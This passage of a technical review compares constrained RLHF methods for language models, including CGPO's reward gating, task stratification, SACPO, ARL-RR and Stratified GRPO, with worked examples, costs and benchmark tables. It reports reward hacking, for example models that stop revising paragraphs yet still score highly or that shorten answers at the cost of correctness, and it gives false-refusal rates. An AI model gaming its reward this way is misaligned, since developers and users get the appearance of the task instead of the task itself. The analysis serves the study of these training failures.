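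Real training restricts the policy, and then the gated reward and the constraint can favour different policies. The expected gated reward is a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{cal}}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{pass}\}\big] = P(\text{pass})\times\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{cal}}\mid\text{pass}\big]$$

A violation loses only the reward that the response would otherwise have earned, so a higher reward on passing responses can make up for a lower pass rate. Suppose a network of limited size could learn either of two behaviours. One always passes and earns 0.45 on average. The other passes 80 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.60 when it does, for an overall average of 0.48. The second behaviour has the higher average gated reward, although the constraint requires the first.

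That penalty can be very small. If the baseline in the mathematics example had scored three points higher than the right answer, the right answer's calibrated reward would be 0.05 instead of 0.50, and the push towards it would be about a tenth as strong. The incentive to pass is therefore weakest on prompts where the reward model scores passing responses furthest below the baseline, although its errors matter most on those prompts.

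The limit on drift has a similar effect. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and KL_max is 5. Under CRPG, the reward for a correct solution reaches zero once the solution is *e*⁵ (about 148) times as likely as it was at the start. At that point the policy solves the problem about 15 per cent of the time, and CRPG does not reward further improvement.

A developer could strengthen the gate by giving failures a negative reward instead of zero. In the example with two behaviours, any penalty above 0.15 would make the first behaviour the better one. But the developer would then have to choose the size of the penalty, which is another weight.

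CGPO also lacks the feedback that *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* gets from learning a multiplier for its pass-or-fail criteria. If one response in ten still fails late in training, the penalty for each failure stays the same. Without a multiplier, though, nothing oscillates, and an impossible criterion can't drive a penalty up forever. Gating is best understood as a strong incentive to meet the constraint, and its strength depends on the reward model and the baseline.

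### Prompts on which every response fails

Gating can teach a model which of its responses to prefer, but only if at least one passes. If the policy passes 1 per cent of the time on a prompt, eight samples will all fail in 92 per cent of rounds, and even 64 will all fail in 53 per cent. When every sample fails, CODPO and CRRAFT skip the prompt. Under CRPG, all the rewards are zero, and subtracting the batch average makes each failed response slightly less likely. This discourages particular mistakes but doesn't show the model what a passing response looks like.

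Pass-or-fail tests would probably suit a coding example that Xu and colleagues present as a contrast between a bad response and a good one. The task is to check whether a number is a perfect cube. The reward model gives 1.8 to a response that types out a long list of cubes, and 0.96 to a short calculation that the researchers label as high quality. The list has wrong entries, including 2,163 where 2,197 (13 cubed) should be. The calculation is also wrong, because it takes a square root instead of a cube root. For 27, it rounds the square root down to 5, cubes that to get 125, and concludes that 27 is not a cube. Unit tests on 27 and 2,197 would fail both responses.

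An optimiser without a gate can do harm when every response to a prompt is poor. GRPO standardises scores within each group, so the least bad of 16 useless responses gets as much credit as an excellent response would. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to revise paragraphs of scientific papers in response to reviewers' comments. Their reward measured how probable the model's reasoning made an expert's revision, with extra weight on the words whose probability depended most on the reasoning. In some runs, the model stopped revising the paragraph but still received high rewards.

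Their remedy, rubric-gating, accepts or rejects whole groups of responses. For each prompt, a copy of the model from before training writes up to ten yes-or-no requirements, and the researchers check that the expert's answer satisfies them. The policy then generates 16 responses. The update uses the group only if at least one response satisfies each requirement and the four responses with the highest reward each satisfy at least 60 per cent of the requirements. Otherwise the update skips the group, and the prompt appears again in a later pass through the data. On the revision task, the gate rejected about a fifth of the groups.

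This is far more lenient than CGPO's rule, because a response in an accepted group can fail several requirements and still become more likely. The gate only stops the model from learning when even its best-scoring responses are poor.

### Gating against adding the verdicts to the reward

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative, which is to turn the requirements into a score and add it to the reward. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini preferred the trained model's response to the untrained model's:

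| Training signal | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score only | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| Main reward only | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Main reward and rubric score, averaged | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| Main reward with rubric gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| The same, training only on selected prompts | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Averaging the two signals did worse than using either alone, and the model again stopped revising paragraphs. The researchers compare this result with the last row and conclude that rubrics work better as constraints than as rewards.

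The comparison between gating and averaging is less clean than the paper suggests. It describes the rubric judgements in the two versions as identical, but its own account of the method shows that they differed. The gate used yes-or-no requirements that the starting model wrote and judged itself. The averaged version used graded criteria, some written by GPT-5 and others generated during training, and GPT-4o scored each one from 0 to 2. The difference in results could therefore come from the type of rubric or the judge as well as from gating. Adding the gate to the main reward with nothing else changed raised the win rate from 57.8 to 61.6 per cent on revision and from 54.2 to 56.1 per cent on medical questions, which is better evidence that the gate helped. How it compares with a well-designed additive score is still open.

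On new prompts, the share of requirements satisfied also rose after training, from 46 to 81 per cent for revision and from 52 to 78 per cent for medical questions. These figures compare the full method with the untrained model, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the gate.

Gating had no measurable effect in another experiment. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a GRPO reward that scores each step of the model's reasoning on seven criteria. If a step's logic or factual accuracy scores below 0.5, the lower of those two scores replaces the step's weighted average. The paper attributes the lack of effect to the optimiser still receiving a single number, in which other scores can offset a bad step. That is plausible, since the step scores are averaged and then added to a score for the final outcome with a weight of 3. A response with a faulty step could still earn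 most of the available reward. In CGPO, a failure removes the reward for the entire response.

### Choosing which reward to gate

CGPO uses correctness to gate a preference score. In GDPO, Liu and colleagues keep correctness as a reward and use it to gate a second, easier one:

$$r_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{easy}}(x,y)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r_{\mathrm{main}}(x,y)\ge t\}$$

The last factor is 1 if the main reward reaches its threshold *t*, and 0 if it doesn't. In their mathematics experiments, the main reward is for correctness and the easy one is for staying within 4,000 tokens. The total rewards show why this helps:

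| Response | Added separately | Length reward gated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, over the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, over the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 2 |

Simply adding the correctness and length rewards gives a short wrong answer the same total as a long correct one. Training on this ungated sum brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With the gate, correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

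The gate also made changes to the weights have the effect a developer would expect. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers. A developer can therefore use a gate to prioritise one criterion over another, and a weight to adjust the balance among responses that meet the first.

Results with the gate still depended on the optimiser. With ordinary GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on the AIME competition only to 53.3 per cent, below the model's score before training, and 29.2 per cent of answers were too long. With the same gated reward, GDPO did better on both measures, but its gain in accuracy was largest on AIME. On four other mathematics benchmarks, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 percentage points, and over-long answers became more common on all four.

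For programming tasks, Liu and colleagues combined a gate with partial credit. The main reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, and the length reward applied only if it passed all of them. In one version, they added a separate reward for programs that ran without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, this cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent under GDPO and left the pass rate almost unchanged. A program that runs but gives some wrong answers still earns some reward, so the model can learn from attempts that CGPO's coding judge would reject.

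### Near misses and gross failures

A pass-or-fail gate gives the same zero to a program that fails one test and to one that doesn't run. It also treats a slightly careless answer and a complete guide to a crime alike. The gate is simple and suits criteria such as a correct final answer, but it gives a failing policy no reward for improvements that fall short of passing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) softens the rule a little. A response's reward is a weighted sum over many criteria, some of them marked as essential. The reward becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. The aim is still to stop extra merits from offsetting an essential failure, but a single partly met criterion no longer reduces the reward to zero.

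Multiplying by a score that can only be 0 or 1 has the same effect as a gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses this equivalence to treat multiplication as a soft gate for continuous rewards. In its RLHF experiments, multiplying the task reward by a length score shortened responses while matching the task reward of standard GRPO. Versions that granted the length bonus only above a fixed reward threshold did worse and made responses too short at every threshold tried. The paper attributes this to instability from the hard cut-off. A hard gate suits a reward model's scores less well than checked mathematics answers, because the scores have no natural pass mark.

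OpenAI used multiplication for safety in GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt is

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Severe or definite violations get *s* = 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful they are. Borderline violations get something in between. In the three-response example, the products are 0 for the full answer, 0.18 for the careful one and 0 for the refusal. Multiplication therefore selects the careful answer, as the gate at 0.5 did.

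A refusal can also earn a high reward under this scheme, because the helpfulness score counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal and safer alternatives. This avoids the problem with the gate at 0.7, where the refusal passed but earned no more than a failure.

The graded safety score reintroduces some trade-off between criteria. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.6 gets a higher overall score (0.6) than a fully compliant response with a helpfulness score of 0.5 (0.5). Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the safety policy, but the formula prevents helpfulness from offsetting a violation only when the safety score is zero.

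They compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained with the new method and the other trained either to comply or to refuse. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained with the new method gave safer responses to dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and was about as safe on the rest. Its unsafe responses also tended to be less harmful. On a separate sample of prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of its responses safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found its response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 per cent.

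A graded penalty should produce this lower severity, since it rewards a model for making a bad response less bad. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward formula, because the new method also changed the earlier fine-tuning stage to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer within the policy, and a refusal with alternatives. The researchers also didn't compare multiplication with a pass-or-fail gate or a learned multiplier. Automated helpfulness scores rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, since a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal that offers safety information scores 2.

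## Stratification and what it costs

Xu and colleagues use the word "stratification" only in the abstract of their paper on CGPO and never define it. The word best describes how the method sorts each prompt into exactly one task, such as general chat or mathematics. Each task has its own reward model, judges, limit on KL divergence and number of sampled responses.

### Why prompts need different rules

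Xu and colleagues argue that a mix of 90 per cent helpfulness and 10 per cent harmlessness may work well for safe prompts but lead to risky responses to dangerous ones. The dangerous and innocent prompts from earlier sections show that sometimes no single weight suits both. Without a KL penalty, the policy stops giving the dangerous full answer only when the weight on safety exceeds 1. On the innocent prompts, the hedged answer scores higher than the direct one once the weight exceeds 0.67. Any weight high enough to prevent the dangerous answer therefore makes the model hedge on innocent questions, and a weight of 0.8 produces both faults.

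Once the prompts are sorted, a developer could use a weight of 0.5 for the harmless ones and 1.5 for the dangerous ones. CGPO goes further and uses only one reward model for each task, so a response to a harmful request gets no reward for being engaging.

Tasks also differ in how much exploration they need. Xu and colleagues use a loose KL limit and more samples per prompt for instruction following, mathematics and coding, where the judges are precise and the model may need many attempts to find a correct response. They use a tighter limit and fewer samples for general chat. The paper does not give the values.

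### Meta's five tasks

Developers can sort prompts when they collect them, or give a language model the definition of each task and let it do the sorting. Meta's experiment has five tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Reward model | Judge used only for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Conversations, trivia, school science, questions that tend to trigger false refusals | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
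| Instruction following | Synthetic prompts with checkable rules, such as using only capital letters | Helpfulness | Script that checks the rules |
| Mathematics and coding | Standard problem sets | Helpfulness | Scripts that match answers or run unit tests |
| Engagement | Real users' conversations with chatbots | Engagement | None |
| Harmful intent | Prompts used to train the safety reward model | Safety | LlamaGuard2, a model that detects unsafe content |

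A false-refusal judge and a style judge also cover two tasks each. One of the false-refusal judge's tasks is general chat. The paper does not describe the style judge. The factuality judge checks only the trivia and science questions, because it compares the response with a stored answer. Three tasks share the helpfulness reward model. Xu and colleagues found these tasks were positively correlated, and expected one model trained on all the data to do better than three separate ones.

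Each round of training goes through the tasks in turn. For task *l*, the policy generates responses to a batch of that task's prompts, and the task's judges and reward model assess them. The task's optimiser then computes a gradient *g*ₗ, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to do better on that task. Once every task has a gradient, the algorithm adds them together and updates the network once:

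$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \sum_{l=1}^{L} \rho_l\, g_l(\pi_{w_t})$$

Here *w* stands for the network's parameters, α for the step size, and ρₗ for the weight the developer sets for each task before training.

CGPO removes the weights within a task but brings them back between tasks. These weights would matter little if the network could learn any distribution for each prompt separately, because it could then improve on one task without making the others worse. Xu and colleagues accept that a large enough model could in principle do as well as possible on both safe and unsafe prompts. In a real network, though, all the tasks share the same parameters. Suppose the harmful-intent gradient pushes the model to refuse more often, and the general-chat gradient pushes equally hard in the opposite direction. With equal weights the two cancel out, but with a weight of 0.7 on harmful intent and 0.3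 on general chat, the model refuses more.

A task's influence also depends on the size of its gradient. CRPG subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, so a task on which all the responses earn similar rewards has little effect on the update, whatever its weight. The balance between tasks can therefore shift during training even with fixed weights. The paper does not report the weights, and its conclusion lists adapting them automatically as future work. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem in their later work on mathematics by using CGPO with a single task.

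### Two established ideas with similar names

In statistics, stratified sampling is a way of estimating an average more precisely. Suppose a model handles all benign prompts safely and half of the harmful ones, and 10 per cent of prompts are harmful. Testing 1,000 random prompts gives an estimate of the overall safety rate with a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. Testing exactly 900 benign and 100 harmful prompts reduces this to 0.50 points, because the number of harmful prompts no longer varies by chance. CGPO similarly reserves part of every round for each task by giving it a fixed batch size, but it trains each group towards a different goal instead of using the groups to measure one quantity better.

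Stratification can also suggest that some goals rank above others. Under a strict (or lexicographic) priority ordering, a policy must do as well as possible on the highest goal, and lower goals only break ties. CGPO does not rank its tasks this way. Within a task, the judges are meant to take priority over the reward model, though the gated update only approximates this.

### Splitting the objectives: two stages

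A developer can also keep all the prompts together and train on one criterion at a time. SACPO, the method of Wachi and colleagues, first trains the model for helpfulness and then trains the result for safety. This works in theory because the exponential of a sum is a product, so the closed form for the constrained optimum splits into two factors:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r+\lambda g}{\beta}\right) = \underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)}_{\text{helpfulness stage}} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{g}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

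The helpfulness stage gives the best policy for the reward alone, up to a normalising constant. The whole expression then has the same form as the standard solution, with the helpful model as the reference policy, safety as the score and β/λ as the KL coefficient. A developer can therefore run an ordinary training method twice, changing the reference model and the coefficient for the second run.

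In the three-response example, with β = 0.1, λ = 1.04 and a uniform reference policy, the stages give:

| | A (full answer) | B (careful answer) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After training for reward | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.005% |
| After training for safety | 34% | 16% | 50% |

The last row matches the result of training on both scores together. The factors can be multiplied in either order, so the order of the stages makes no difference in theory. Wachi and colleagues note that this depends on the usual KL penalty, because other measures of distance from the reference policy give formulas that do not factorise.

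The example also shows why results may differ in practice. The helpfulness stage leaves the probability of refusal at 1 in 22,000, and the safety stage then has to raise it to 1 in 2. A real optimiser with limited data may not make such a large correction exactly, which could contribute to the gaps that Wachi and colleagues sometimes found between the two orders.

Separating the stages lets developers use different kinds of data for each. Wachi and colleagues combined DPO with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which needs only a label of good or bad for each response instead of ranked pairs. Training for helpfulness with KTO and then for safety with DPO worked well. Using DPO for helpfulness and KTO for safety worked much worse, and the researchers do not know why.

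GPT-4 judged the models' responses against those of Safe RLHF's models, using 129 ordinary prompts to test helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones to test safety. Several models trained first for helpfulness and then for safety with DPO did better than Safe RLHF's on both. With 83 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate can be as large as 11 percentage points, so small differences in safety could be due to chance.

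To find λ with fewer training runs, Wachi and colleagues also propose P-SACPO, which trains the safety stage once with a high λ and then averages the parameters of the helpful model and the very safe one. Changing the proportions changes the trade-off between helpfulness and safety without further training. If they instead averaged the two models' log-probabilities, giving the safe model a weight of *q*, the closed form implies that the result would be exactly the optimum for a multiplier of *q* times the high λ. Averaging the parameters only approximates this, but it did better than averaging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety.

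### Splitting the objectives: taking turns

SACPO trains on each criterion once. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (March 2026), Lan, Xiong and colleagues proposed returning to each criterion repeatedly. Their method, ARL-RR, uses rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no requirements worth different numbers of points. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health-related prompts with rubrics from experts.

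Requirements vary by prompt. One prompt may need the correct dose of a drug, and another may need a question about the patient's symptoms. ARL-RR therefore sorts the requirements into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, awareness of context, and quality of communication. In each pass through the data, GRPO compares the sampled responses on one class and rewards only that class, and the next pass uses the next class.

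Taking turns produced better models than adding up all the points at each of four model sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Scores rose by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was slightly smaller when a language model sorted the requirements instead of experts.

Lan and colleagues explain the gain with a theorem about variance. If the class scores have equal variances and are not perfectly correlated, their weighted average varies less than any single score. With five equally weighted classes and correlations below 0.3, for example, the average has less than 44 per cent of the variance of a single class. Consistent with this, they measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined score and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. They argue that a combined score therefore separates good responses from mediocre ones less clearly.

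GRPO's standardisation cancels any change in the scale of the scores, so lower variance alone cannot explain why the combined score did worse. Part of stratification's gain may come from concentrating on one kind of mistake at a time. The experiments also don't show whether GDPO, which standardises each score separately, would do as well.

The order of the classes affected ARL-RR's results, whereas in SACPO's theory the order makes no difference. SACPO uses the model from the helpfulness stage as the reference for the safety stage, so the KL penalty helps preserve what the model has learned. ARL-RR keeps the original model as its reference, with a very small KL coefficient of 0.001. While it trains for communication, nothing in the reward stops accuracy from falling. ARL-RR also sets no thresholds, so it separates the objectives without constraining any of them.

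### Splitting the sampled responses

Responses to the same prompt can also be too different to compare fairly. In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train models to answer questions using a search engine. They group the sampled responses by number of searches and standardise each response's reward within its group.

Suppose a model answers one question eight times. Four answers use one search, and three of them are correct. The other four use three searches, and only one is correct. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the scores are:

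| Answer | Compared with all eight | Compared within its group |
|---|---|---|
| One search, correct | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| One search, wrong | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Three searches, correct | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Three searches, wrong | −0.50 | −0.25 |

When all eight answers are compared, the scores of the three-search answers add up to −1, so training makes that strategy less common. When the three-search answers are compared only with each other, their scores add up to zero, and the correct one gets more credit because most of the similar attempts failed.

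Zhu and colleagues call the difference between the two columns "cross-stratum bias". The name is misleading, because comparing responses with the overall average gives essentially the right gradient for raising the expected reward. That gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_k p_k \nabla\mu_k + \sum_k \mu_k \nabla p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of using *k* searches and μₖ is the average reward when the model does so. The first sum improves each strategy, and the second shifts the model towards the strategies that work best. Zhu and colleagues prove that their stratified scores follow a reweighted version of the first sum only. On their own, the scores don't directly train the model to search more often when searching helps, or less often when it doesn't.

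Leaving out the overall comparison can still be useful early in training. A model that has not yet learned to combine several searches will do badly at it, and the comparison may discourage the strategy before the model has had enough practice. In the experiments, models trained with ordinary GRPO settled at about one search per question, while those trained with the stratified method reached about 2.5.

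Small groups are another problem. A response with no others in its group always scores zero, and two responses with different rewards get the same standardised scores however far apart the rewards are. Zhu and colleagues therefore blend the stratified score with the ordinary GRPO score, which also restores some of the missing second sum. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was:

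| Starting model (3 billion parameters) | GRPO | Stratified scores only | Blended scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3% | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| Instruction-tuned | 29.2% | 39.9% | 40.5% |

Blending improved the base model more than stratifying did. The gain over GRPO on the instruction-tuned model was large partly because GRPO's training collapsed.

### A 95 per cent threshold for each group

Grouping prompts matters most for safety when a constraint applies to an average. Suppose again that 90 per cent of prompts are benign and the model handles all of them safely, while it handles only half of the harmful ones safely. The overall rate is

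$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%$$

The model meets a 95 per cent threshold overall but fails on half of the harmful prompts. Applying the same threshold to each group of prompts reveals the failure.

If a group makes up a share *s* of the prompts and the overall threshold is *b*, the pass rate within the group can be as low as 1 − (1 − *b*)/*s*. With a 95 per cent threshold, the minimum is 75 per cent for a group that makes up a fifth of the prompts, 50 per cent for a tenth, and zero for a twentieth. To guarantee 95 per cent within a group that makes up a tenth of the prompts, the overall threshold would have to be 99.5 per cent.

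The same thing can happen inside a group. If a fifth of the harmful prompts concern weapons, a 95 per cent threshold on harmful prompts still allows the model to fail on a quarter of the weapons prompts. CGPO's stated requirement avoids this because every response has to pass. Sorting the prompts determines which judges each response has to pass, but doesn't make that requirement stricter.

### Prompts that are hard to sort

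Many requests belong to more than one group. A request for a short program that steals saved passwords is a coding task, a harmful request and an instruction about length. If it goes into the coding group, CGPO's unit tests check only whether the program works. If it goes into the harmful-intent group, LlamaGuard2 checks whether the response is unsafe, but no unit tests run. A developer could give a prompt several labels and apply all the matching judges, but several reward models would then apply too, and the developer would have to choose one or go back to weighting them.

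Meta's groups overlap more than their names suggest. The general chat and engagement groups both include real users' conversations with chatbots, so similar questions can train the model to be helpful in one group and to win users' approval in the other. In one of the paper's examples of reward hacking, the user asks what little-known things could kill a person instantly. Xu and colleagues list this question under safety, but a worried parent might also ask it.

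Sorting a harmful prompt into general chat is worse than skipping the safety judge. The false-refusal judge for general chat receives only the response, so it cannot determine whether a refusal was justified and depends on the sorting to remove every harmful prompt. If one remains, a refusal gets no reward, while a helpful answer can pass and be rewarded. If 10 per cent of prompts are harmful and the sorting misses 2 per cent of those, the reward would favour the wrong behaviour on about 1,200 responses in a run of 614,400.

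Running the safety judge on every response would prevent that. A harmful answer would fail the safety check and a refusal would still fail the false-refusal check, so neither would be rewarded. A careful answer that avoids the harm could pass both.

Some groups are too small to measure. If a model responds safely to all 20 test prompts about a rare kind of harm, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 prompts with no failures. Safe RLHF uses 14 categories of harm, so testing them all to this standard would take 826 prompts, and more if any responses fail. Finer groups therefore reveal more failures but need more test data. Small groups also give noisy gradients during training, unless the developer samples them more often than they occur in use.

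### Is CGPO cost-efficient?

The abstract calls CGPO's constrained optimisation "cost-efficient", and the body says the method is as efficient as conventional RLHF, but neither claim comes with a running time or GPU-hour count. In their survey of language models, *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, Ferrag, Tihanyi and Debbah (2025) instead expect CGPO to need more computing because it uses several reward models and judges, but they give no measurements either.

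Besides the policy itself and a reference model, the methods need the following:

| Method | Reward or cost models | Judges | Value networks | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PPO baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CGPO | 3 | At least 3 language models, plus scripts | 0 | 0 |
| Safe RLHF | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SACPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARL-RR | 0 | 1 language model | 0 | 0 |
| Stratified GRPO | 0 | 1 script | 0 | 0 |

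PPO uses a value network to predict how well a response will score. This network needs more computing resources than a reward model of the same size because it must be trained during the run, while reward models and judges only score the responses.

Meta's published settings allow a rough estimate of how many judgements sorting saves. Training ran for 600 steps with a batch size of 1,024. If the batch size counts responses, the policy generated 614,400 of them. Suppose also that each of the five tasks supplied a fifth of the responses, and that each judge read every response in its tasks. Xu and colleagues count seven constraints, which fits the listed judges if mathematics and coding count separately. The number of judgements would be:

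| | Every judge on every response | Only the task's judges |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 4,300,800 | 983,040 |
| Judges known to be language models | 1,843,200 | 491,520 |

Sorting would cut the total by 77 per cent compared with running every judge on every response. The real total is probably lower still, since the factuality judge runs on only part of general chat. The comparison is not a realistic one, however, because several judges need something to compare the response with. A unit test cannot check a poem, and most conversations have no stored correct answer.

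The saving in computing is smaller than the saving in judgements. As a rule of thumb, reading or generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Meta's policy and its largest reward model each have 70 billion parameters. Generating a response, scoring it, comparing it with the reference policy and training on it together take about as much computing as six readings by a 70-billion-parameter model. The known language-model judges have 8, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Running all three on every response would add about 20 per cent to the computing, while running each only on its own tasks adds about 4 or 5 per cent.

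By the same estimate, extending the 8-billion-parameter safety judge to every response would add about 1.5 per cent to the computing needed, a small increase for protection against badly sorted prompts. A 70-billion-parameter value network would add more than half. CGPO could therefore well need less computing than PPO, depending on the size of Meta's value network, which the paper does not report. These figures ignore the length of the judges' instructions and the fact that generating text uses hardware less efficiently than reading it.

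Sorting also doesn't reduce memory use. The three judges take up about 172 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, no matter how few responses they process.

### Costs that researchers measured

Lan and colleagues do report running times. Their grader, a model with 32 billion parameters, reads only the active class of requirements, so each training step took less than 55 per cent of the time needed with the combined score:

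| Policy size | Combined score, seconds per step | One class at a time, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 220 | 90 |
| 4 billion | 260 | 120 |
| 8 billion | 290 | 140 |
| 14 billion | 340 | 180 |

A full rubric averages 672 tokens, compared with 80 to 282 for a single class. However, covering every requirement once takes five passes, which took 53,200 seconds in total, compared with 37,000 for one pass with the combined score. Scoring one class at a time is still a real saving, because ARL-RR achieved better results with the same number of steps.

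Using a smaller grader also saves time. For the four-billion-parameter policy with the combined score, replacing the 32-billion-parameter grader with a four-billion-parameter one cut the time per step from 260 to 135 seconds, but lowered the final score from 0.69 to 0.63, as measured by the larger grader.

Lan and colleagues also searched for a good order of classes. Before each pass, they trained one copy of the model per class, on part of that class's data, then chose the class whose copy scored best. Using 20 per cent of the data for these trials raised the final score from 0.712 to 0.738 and the total time from 160,000 to 190,000 seconds. The five trials ran in parallel, so the increase in time understates the extra computation. By the paper's formula, the trials doubled the GPU hours.

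### Fewer multipliers, more settings

With CGPO, the developer doesn't have to tune multipliers. A primal-dual method with seven constraints would typically need seven starting values and seven learning rates, although many could be the same. But CGPO needs a KL limit, a number of samples per prompt, a batch size and a weight for each task. Five tasks need 20 numbers, in addition to the choice of reward model, judges and optimiser.

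Xu and colleagues say in their abstract that CGPO "does not require extensive hyper-parameter tuning", yet they tailored the optimiser's settings to each task. They do not say how many runs this took. Some of the tuning may be easy, since a developer can test different numbers of samples for mathematics without running the other tasks. The weights between tasks are harder to set, because their effect appears only when the model trains on all the tasks together.

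Sorting and multipliers are also separate choices. A primal-dual method could use the same five tasks with a multiplier for each constraint, and would then need settings for both the tasks and the multipliers. A developer could also use CGPO's judges with the same KL limit and sample count for every task. A fair test of tuning effort would give each method the same number of trial runs, as Moskovitz and colleagues did when they compared learned multipliers with fixed weights.

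## What Meta's experiment shows

Xu and colleagues tested CGPO in 2024 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.0 language model. CGPO beat the PPO and DPO baselines on most benchmarks, and its judges prevented a collapse in coding scores. But on test prompts, the trained models still broke the constraints, and no run measured how much splitting by task contributed.

### How the runs differed

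The researchers first fine-tuned the pretrained model on example responses, then ran 3,000 steps of DPO on preference data. They call the result the warm-up model. They then trained it separately with each of CGPO's three optimisers: CRPG, a policy gradient method; CRRAFT, which fine-tunes on the best passing response; and CODPO, which contrasts a passing response with a failing one. All three runs used the same five tasks, three reward models and judges.

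The PPO baseline also started from the warm-up model and ran for the same 600 steps with the same batch size of 1,024. It had no judges and used a single reward model, trained on all the preference data, for every prompt. The DPO baseline continued the warm-up to 14,000 steps. CGPO therefore differs from PPO in its optimiser, reward models, judges, splitting of prompts and the settings the researchers tailored to each task.

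The experiment also doesn't compare CGPO with a carefully tuned weighted sum. The sizes of the datasets determined how PPO's reward model balanced helpfulness, safety and engagement, and safety data made up roughly a fifth of the preference pairs. Xu and colleagues don't mention trying other proportions, and a better mix might have narrowed the gap between PPO and CGPO.

### The scores

AlpacaEval-2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's own. MBPP and HumanEval are sets of short Python problems, which the researchers tested both with and without four worked examples in the prompt. The final scores, as percentages, were:

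| Benchmark | Warm-up | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 (chat) | 13.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user questions) | 18.8 | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 75 | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 92 | 90 |
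| MBPP, no examples | 51 | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15 | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
| Engagement | 59 | 71 | 81 | 81 | 72 | 79 |
| Unsafe responses (lower is better) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
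| False refusals (lower is better) | 16 | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report gains of 7.4 per cent on AlpacaEval-2 and 12.5 per cent on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard figure is CRRAFT's lead over PPO in percentage points. The AlpacaEval-2 figure does not follow from the table, where CRRAFT leads PPO by 18.4 points and CRPG leads it by 1.1, and no two scores in that row are 7.4 points apart.

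No single model has all the best results. CRPG makes the largest gains in mathematics and coding, but almost no improvement over PPO on AlpacaEval-2. CRRAFT is much better than PPO at chat, but its engagement score is nine points lower.

Xu and colleagues also write that CRPG and CRRAFT significantly outperform both baselines "across all benchmarks", but their table contradicts this. CRPG ties with PPO on engagement and on MBPP with examples, and scores slightly below it on TruthfulQA. CRRAFT scores below PPO on MBPP with examples. CODPO scores well below PPO on both chat benchmarks, and follows instructions less well than the warm-up model it started from.

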